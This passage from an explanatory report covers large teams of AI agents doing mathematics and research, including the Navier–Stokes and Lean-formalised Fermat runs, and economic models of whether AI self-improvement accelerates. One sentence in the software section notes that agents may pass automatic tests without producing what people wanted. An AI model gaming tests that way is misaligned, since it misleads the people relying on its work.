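The ten identical agents worked 7.4 times as fast as the single agent, taking 12 hours instead of 88. They repeated themselves more but still did slightly better overall. Splitting up the problem more than tripled the number of distinct ideas. The log mattered even more for results, because the specialists without it made no improvements in their last 125 trials. Each setup ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to luck.

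*AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when teams of four agents tried to speed up programs that run on AI chips. Sharing findings alone helped in five of seven comparisons and hurt in two. Combining sharing with specialised roles worked best in all seven. Sharing alone hurt only with the weaker of the two models tested, so stronger models may be better at using one another's findings.

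Roles don't always add variety, though. In the study by Chen and colleagues, groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals. Roles may have worked in the language-model experiment because each specialist changed a different part of the program, whereas Chen's experts discussed a single proposal together. Both experiments were far too small for Trammell's ceiling to matter, and Zhou and colleagues say they have not measured how results change with the number of agents. Companies have since run far larger teams, but without the controlled comparisons that Trammell wants.

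### Organised societies and better researchers

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are more hopeful about large numbers of agents, provided that someone organises them well. They think the traditional picture of one machine that keeps making itself smarter is almost certainly wrong. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for minds to work together, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy, but the accounting system could do things that he couldn't.

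Evans and colleagues see the same thing in AI. Some models that reason at length before answering produce what looks like an argument between several people, and experiments that encouraged this made the models more accurate. An agent with a hard problem can also create copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and combine their answers. They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with clear roles and built-in disagreement, as into the agents themselves.

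Kim and colleagues offer some support for this. In their tests, agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator that checked the agents' work kept this to 4.4. In Trammell's terms, a good institution is parallelization technology. The argument from history is a reason to think the ceiling can rise a long way, but it is a poor guide to how fast, because human institutions took centuries to develop and a company can try a new way of organising its agents in an afternoon.

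Another way around the limit is to make each researcher more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that models based on Jones's don't distinguish this from adding researchers. The paper contrasts them with a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Adding pickers of the same height clears the low branches sooner, but the higher apples stay out of reach until someone taller picks them.

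Better researchers can also shorten a chain of serial steps. Suppose a project needs a series of month-long tests, each planned from the result of the one before, and a typical researcher finds the right design on the tenth test. A million typical researchers who all think alike would still need about ten months. A single researcher with better judgment might find it on the third test and finish in three months. Trammell agrees that AI could become better at research much faster than people do, and his ceiling applies only to gains from adding researchers. But if a company has to rely on a huge number of mediocre copies to invent the better researcher, the ceiling still affects how soon they succeed.

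## What large teams of AI agents have done

The largest teams of AI agents described so far have worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents settled a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. Dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 later proved the theorem again in computer-checked form. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company used dozens of agents to check what may be the longest proof people have ever written.

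All four runs used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

| Goal | Agents | Time | Who divided the work | When Lean checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | Staff gave groups different versions of the problem | At the end |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Dozens | 11 days | Agents, with a researcher setting priorities | Throughout |
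| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One lead agent | Throughout |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Staff, who gave the agents an initial plan | Throughout |

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

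OpenAI's staff did much of the organising. They put the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set some easier problems, including the Euler problem, which asks the same question about a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other famous problems and showed them the Euler solution. Partway through, they switched to a newer version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had this help.

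The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents can form about 50 million pairs. If each message had a single recipient, around 95 per cent of those pairs never exchanged a message. The team so avoided most of the communication that slows large human projects, partly because staff and Codex shared some of the information for the agents.

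Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but the agents used a more capable internal model, and OpenAI has not published its running costs.

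### Was it 440 years of work?

If an agent does as much work in an hour as a person does, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours did the equivalent of 880,000 hours of human work. That is 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

This figure is probably too high even under its own assumptions, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after it had seen the Euler solution. The conversion rate is also arbitrary. A conversion based on tokens instead gives about 1,000 working years for the run at 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, and about five years at 100 million.

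The Euler problem allows a rough comparison with people. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year on a version of it, using AI tools and starting from a method that other mathematicians had developed. If both worked on it full time, that is about two working years. OpenAI's Euler team put in about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. However, the pair had AI help, may not have worked full time, and proved a different version of the result that includes an outside force.

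This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI needed 10,000 agents. Whether 1,000 would have taken longer depends partly on how many agents found the decisive ideas. If a single agent found one by luck, a team a tenth the size would have taken about ten times as long to find it, on average. If 200 agents found it in the same hour, about 20 in a team of 1,000 would have found it in that time, and the smaller team would have lost almost no time. The difference also depends on how much of the 88 hours went on steps that had to be done one after another.

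OpenAI's records could show how many agents reached each important step, when they reached it and what they were waiting for. A better test would be to run the same model several times with 1,000 agents and several times with 10,000, giving both the same hints. The real run can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effects of the Euler solution, the newer model or the advice from staff. The Euler result is some evidence that smaller teams can achieve a lot, because about a hundredth as many agents solved a major open problem in 50 hours.

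The dispute over credit also matters here because outside knowledge could have reduced the searching needed. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and later learned that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

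### Two runs at the same proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Anthropic's agents had a proof to work from. They had to write it in Lean, which meant including every step that a human author would skip as obvious and adding a great deal of older mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean.

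The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a difficult statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents didn't edit one another's work. A researcher occasionally told the agents which major theorem to finish next.

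In the second run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Each agent needed its own virtual machine, because when Anthropic had put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them.

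The second team finished about nine times faster than the first, but it wrote only about a third as many tokens (2 billion, compared with 6 billion), so it produced only about three times as many tokens an hour. If the first team had 50 agents (Anthropic says only "dozens"), the average agent in the second team wrote about 15 per cent as many tokens an hour as the average agent in the first. Many of the second team's helper agents may have been waiting for Lean, the lead agent or proofs that their own work depended on.

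The second team may have written less because it used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor results) from the first run. Because of these differences, the two runs don't show how much time the extra agents saved, though they do show that a team of 1,000 can function. At $40 per million tokens written, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the first run would cost about $240,000 and the second about $80,000, not counting the tokens the agents read.

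Axiom's project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, was larger and had more human direction. The classification lists the basic building blocks of a kind of mathematical symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The finished Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

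Axiom had to do more than translate the published proof. It resolved 34 noteworthy departures from the printed record, and it proved one important theorem with a different argument because it had found a problem in the published one. The project is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than pure translation would be, although Axiom's mathematicians were there to help.

### One agent against several at the same cost

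Controlled experiments are much smaller, but they can separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more computing power. Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave single agents and teams the same total amount of computing power. They tested four kinds of work besides financial analysis, where teams made large gains, and a planning game, where teams did worse. The table shows the range of results across four ways of organising a team, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

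| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average across all the tasks. The financial work went well because one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the planning game, making a wall took three short steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then used up its budget on messages.

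Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Better models may not make teams less useful, though, because people also give them harder tasks. The pattern is also rough, since the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains less than 40 per cent of the variation in new cases.

One study found that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold. This figure is an estimate, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The effect on final results was much smaller. Independent agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent. Their answers were combined into one report without anyone comparing them, so one agent's mistake could end up in the report.

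Kim and colleagues made each team divide one agent's budget among its members. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) instead gave every agent a full budget. They compared teams that shared their findings with the same number of agents working separately. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. A team of five agents solved 8.0 per cent of the games, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match the team.

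Most of this gain came from a few of the 25 games. In one of them, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues gave one agent the whole team's budget on that game, its success rate at clearing a single level, rather than the whole game, peaked at 10 per cent. A team sharing one agent's budget did worse than a single agent.

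The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Splitting a small budget among agents leaves each with too little to work with, but a company with plenty of chips can benefit from agents that learn from one another. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was weak at these games. Stronger models might show a smaller gain, since GPT-6 Astra now solves the games easily.

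They also tried a task closer to AI research. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Their best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution and 3,160 for the best program from four agents working separately. Once one agent found a good design, the others adopted it within ten minutes and improved different parts of it. Later, one agent revived a lagging approach by combining it with another agent's.

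Sharing helped much less when the agents couldn't tell which partial solution was better. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, two agents that communicated did no better than two separate attempts. Without a reliable score, agents may abandon a good idea for a worse one.

There is less evidence about the best size for a team. Wu and colleagues had teams develop apps and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. This result measures efficiency, not speed, and a company in a hurry might accept the extra token use if a larger team still finished sooner. Anthropic's 1,000 agents also had a job that was easier to divide than app development, since each statement could be proved separately.

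Another problem arises when agents work for people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when agents shared a budget. This problem matters less for a laboratory whose agents share a goal than for an economy where agents have different owners.

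Even agents with the same goal may need a clear structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Prove2Me and the lead agent both let agents on the Fermat teams treat one another as tools.

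### How many attempts succeed

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

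About 3 per cent of the attempts were useful, but the agent did not make them in parallel. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that it "explores serially" and learns as it goes. He added that, without more specific instructions, its work seemed to resemble hyperparameter tuning, or adjusting the numerical settings that control training.

A team might still have done the same work much faster. The 20 improvements added to one another, so by Trammell's proposed test for past discoveries, different agents could perhaps have found many of them at the same time. The experiments took about four minutes each on average, so ten agents with ten times the equipment could have run all 700 in about five hours, though without some of what the single agent learned from earlier trials.

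In the first Fermat run, by contrast, the agents used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved, or 97 per cent, in the final proof. Even the failed early attempts supplied about 7 per cent of the proof's substantive lines. Nearly everything the agents built was useful because Wiles had already worked out how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Progress on an open problem is less predictable. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a partial result related to the problem. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions together used 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the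 Navier–Stokes total.

A low success rate is acceptable when each attempt takes little time and computing power. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments had needed a month on a large cluster of chips, finding 20 small improvements would have been a poor use of the equipment.

### Work without a proof checker

In the Fermat and finite simple groups projects, people could split the goal into thousands of smaller statements, and a program called Lean could check each proof. An agent could build on another's theorem without reading its proof. If an agent made a mistake, Lean rejected that proof and the error didn't spread.

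The Navier–Stokes run fits this description less well. Nobody had a plan for the proof, so OpenAI divided the agents among possible answers and approaches, most of which were bound to fail. Lean checked the finished argument but didn't show which unfinished ideas were promising. The run is therefore better evidence that large teams can help with open-ended research, but it is the run in which it is hardest to judge how much team size contributed.

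Even in mathematics, an automatic check covers only part of what people want. Lean accepted both Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a later version a seventh as long. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage if people do it badly. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, thinks Anthropic's result shows nothing new about mathematics itself. He also told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

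Software is harder to judge. Google claimed that agents had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser and colleagues independently examined the claim in May 2026. The figure means little without a definition of what counts as an operating system. One that starts up and runs a demonstration is a much smaller achievement than one that runs ordinary programs for months without losing data. The figure's significance also depends on how much existing code the agents reused, and whether the price includes failed attempts and the time of the people who wrote the instructions. Automatic tests can help, but somebody has to choose them, and agents may pass them without producing what people wanted.

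Much AI research falls between these cases. Teams of agents have done well when they could score their work within minutes, such as by measuring a program's size, speed or accuracy. Developers can also make more work checkable by writing tests or breaking a vague goal into measurable ones. This may take skilled people a lot of time, and some goals, such as choosing which scientific question to study, may have no good test.

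In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do. The mathematical results make that doubt harder to sustain for problems with a clear right answer. To test Naam's view properly, a company would have to give one agent a whole team's budget to work on a major open problem, as Park and colleagues did with a computer game.

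## AI improving AI: when the feedback speeds up and when it fades

Unlike proving a theorem, finding a better way to build AI gives a team of agents better agents, or more of them, to look for the next improvement. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion rests on this feedback loop, but the loop fades if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

### The standard model

The usual model tracks one quantity, software quality (A), which covers everything that makes AI systems better apart from the chips, such as algorithms, training data and code. Researchers normally measure it in computing power. If this year's methods can train an AI system to a given standard with half the computing power last year's needed, A has doubled.

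Chan and colleagues use a version of Jones's equation in which research effort (E) replaces the number of researchers:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ again stands for the stepping-on-toes effect and β for the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a percentage growth rate, which makes it easier to see what β does:

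growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 1 and a company's researchers improve its software by 10 per cent a year. Once the software is twice as good, the same researchers will improve it by only 5 per cent a year, because they have used up the easier ideas. If λ is also 1, the company has to double its research effort to get back to 10 per cent. Economists have found a similar pattern in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

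A company with human researchers increases E by hiring. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If a doubling of A comes from models that are cheaper to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If it comes from cheaper training, the company gets a better model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. In both cases E is proportional to A, which gives

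growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, the research workforce grows faster than the research gets harder, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

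Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last. The table shows what happens if each takes three times as many as the one before, and if each takes one and a half times as many.

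| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The tipping point is where the number of papers needed doubles, because the workforce doubles too. r is about 0.6 in the left-hand case and about 1.7 in the right-hand case.

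In the right-hand case, the doubling time shrinks so fast that software quality would become infinite after eight months. That can't happen on real chips, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much the software could improve before then.

### What the historical data show

Nobody has observed r under full automation, but researchers can estimate it from human research. If software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Forethought notes that a typical class of computer algorithm has become about 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of 4, though Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution.

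Chan and colleagues rely on more careful estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. The 90 per cent intervals, which should have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, are wide:

- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models
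- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
- 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error

Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. In computer chess, an older study found a central value of 0.83.

### Seventeen months, or never

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields to see how fast progress might accelerate. The averages are a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

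They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The next table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ, keeping β at 1.01.

| λ | r | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
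|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 40 months | The same |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 8.3 months | 56 months | Half |

At a λ of 0.90, progress never gets faster than it was on the first day.

A λ of 1.40 is doubtful because it means that adding researchers brings more than proportional gains, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Ten times the research effort would make progress 25 times as fast, and a hundred times the effort about 630 times as fast. Growing fields may have some advantages of this kind, since people can specialise, but these seem unlikely to outweigh all the duplication, especially among identical copies of an AI.

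However, lowering λ and leaving β alone isn't quite fair either, because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out, historical growth rates can determine only the ratio of the two exponents. If λ is really 0.90 and the historical r of 1.39 is right, then β must be about 0.65. Progress still accelerates, because that depends on r, but the tenfold speed-up comes after about 25 months instead of the 17 months given by the implausible, higher λ.

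### Why r could be too high or too low

Ho and Whitfill's count of researchers is a rough measure of effort. It misses relevant work in neighbouring fields, such as a technique for training networks with many layers that computer vision researchers developed and language models now use. But counting those fields would also bring in a lot of irrelevant research. Either error affects r only if the number of people wrongly left out or included has grown at a different rate from the rest.

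A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements help much more when a company has a lot of chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains to those trained with little. Anyone who credits all of that gain to researchers will overestimate what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

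*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that methods for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In the extreme case the paper describes, new algorithms stop improving a company's AI once the company lacks the computing power to exploit them. But the paper also suggests that the gap may exist because companies expected to have more chips every year, and so had good reason to look for methods that suit larger scales. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

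Experiments need computing power as well as researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for computing power, but their two calculations gave very different answers.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as better fine-tuning or better tools for agents. Existing estimates for AI also measure how efficiently developers can train models, although the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can run them. And the model used to estimate r may give too little weight to the quality of researchers relative to their number.

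### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* addresses the last two problems by splitting AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks are complements, so a company needs all of them done.

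In this model, neither making AI cheaper nor extending it to more tasks is enough on its own. If AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and gets cheaper every month, but never learns to do the rest, research will eventually move only as fast as people can do the remaining 10 per cent. If AI instead learns to do more and more of the tasks but never gets cheaper, the company's chips can supply only a fixed amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

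Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, the paper estimates that the amount of AI work done with the same computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, very close to the tipping point.

The paper measures capability by METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in time taken by a skilled person) that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. It calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. These figures give an r of 3.45. It would still be about 1.35 if doing more of one research task could never make up for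 doing less of another.

This is unexpected, because people who doubt an explosion will happen often point to the tasks AI can't do. In the paper's simulations, which vary all the inputs within plausible ranges, efficiency was the tighter limit 80 per cent of the time. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of the runs. According to the paper, that figure shouldn't be read as a probability, since it depends on how wide a range the author allowed for each input. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run would therefore help forecasters more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

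The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. It is based on 96 tasks with human completion times, and on the assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Real systems are much more uneven. If AI can do month-long coding projects but can't judge which projects are worth that much time, the share of research that needs people may shrink far more slowly than the time horizon would imply.

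### The case for a large acceleration

Eth and Davidson think r is probably higher than efficiency data alone suggest. Forethought's list of estimates includes 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Counting improvements made after the main stage of training might as much as double these values, and counting new capabilities might double them again. That leads to a best guess of about 1 to 4. Such a value would not be unusual for a technology. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips that AI uses.

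Forethought then reduces the range to about 0.5 to 2 because its scenario holds the stock of chips fixed. This is a large reduction for a factor nobody has measured, and it moves the bottom of the range from the tipping point to well below it. Forethought concludes that an explosion, in which software might soon be doubling in quality every few days, is "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it.

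Much of Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't need r to be above 1. When AI first takes over the research, the workforce jumps from thousands of people to the equivalent of perhaps millions, and they guess that this one-time jump would cut the doubling time to a month or two. Even with an r of 0.7, a first doubling in one month would lead to a roughly 30-fold improvement within a year, at a time when AI systems were already very capable.

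The same point applies to the example in which the acceleration vanished. With a λ of 0.90, a β of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes one month instead of 4.5, nine doublings take just over a year, compared with more than three years at the recent pace. People living through that year would have good reason to call it an explosion, even though progress would be slowing throughout by the model's definition.

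In a 2025 follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates depend on the size of the initial jump, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits.

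Of the estimate's three inputs, only r is informed by historical data, and its assumed range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6. The other two are guesses, and critics objected that percentages based on them look more precise than they are. The estimate is still useful for showing what someone has to believe to expect ten years of progress in one. A high r isn't enough, because the acceleration would end too soon if physical limits are close.

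### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent:

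(algorithms' response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (AI capability's response to better algorithms)

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities is above 1. The first elasticity is the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

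For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They treat a gain in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to the same gain in computing power, and estimate from past models that tripling either one raises the score by about seven points.

They have almost no evidence on the second elasticity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the score rises by seven points. For the next tripling to come just as quickly, those seven points have to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by roughly 15 per cent, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

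The comparison with progress so far starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, in a survey about the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.6, so the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be for progress to speed up.

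Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration "very rough", and its result depends heavily on the inputs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' productivity is only one part of research. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth 4 per cent. But the calculation also assumes that the gain was spread evenly over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those was worth 19 per cent, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold.

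The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But if research effort has recently grown fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. Research effort may well have grown faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had increased 100-fold in six months.

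Companies' spending offers another way to estimate the missing elasticity. If a company spends sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes up a tenth of its research budget should add about 0.1 per cent to its research effort. Older data suggest that a model one point better on the index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. To reach the threshold, a company would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI models, or all of it if the true figure is 15 per cent. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

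OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share is rising quickly, which is one reason to think the feedback is getting stronger. Another is that newer models are more useful for research. GPT-2 made AI researchers almost no more productive than GPT-1 had, while GPT-5 made them much more productive than GPT-4 had. Chan and colleagues think the loop hasn't reached the threshold but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

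On these figures, full automation would not settle whether progress speeds up or fades. If research effort rose in proportion to software quality, as in the standard model, the second and third elasticities would multiply to exactly 1, and the result would depend on the first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the first is also 1. In the other model, the estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07. Both recent estimates are almost exactly on the line between speeding up and fading, with errors large enough that AI research could be on either side.

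### Spurts that run out

Even if the loop did cross the threshold, it might not stay there. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. However efficient they make that step, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. The software doubles in quality, perhaps very quickly, and then stops improving until someone improves the other step.

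Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its top speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Teams of agents have done best on problems of this kind. A company could therefore see a dramatic acceleration in its first months of automated research that would be a poor guide to the following year.

Buying more chips could also strengthen the software loop. A company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips, which improve its AI even if its researchers have run short of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their model, in which several loops can together sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. They expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower, since a new algorithm can be used almost immediately, while new chips can't be made and used until factories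 and datacentres are ready.

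## Experiments, computing power and waiting time in AI research

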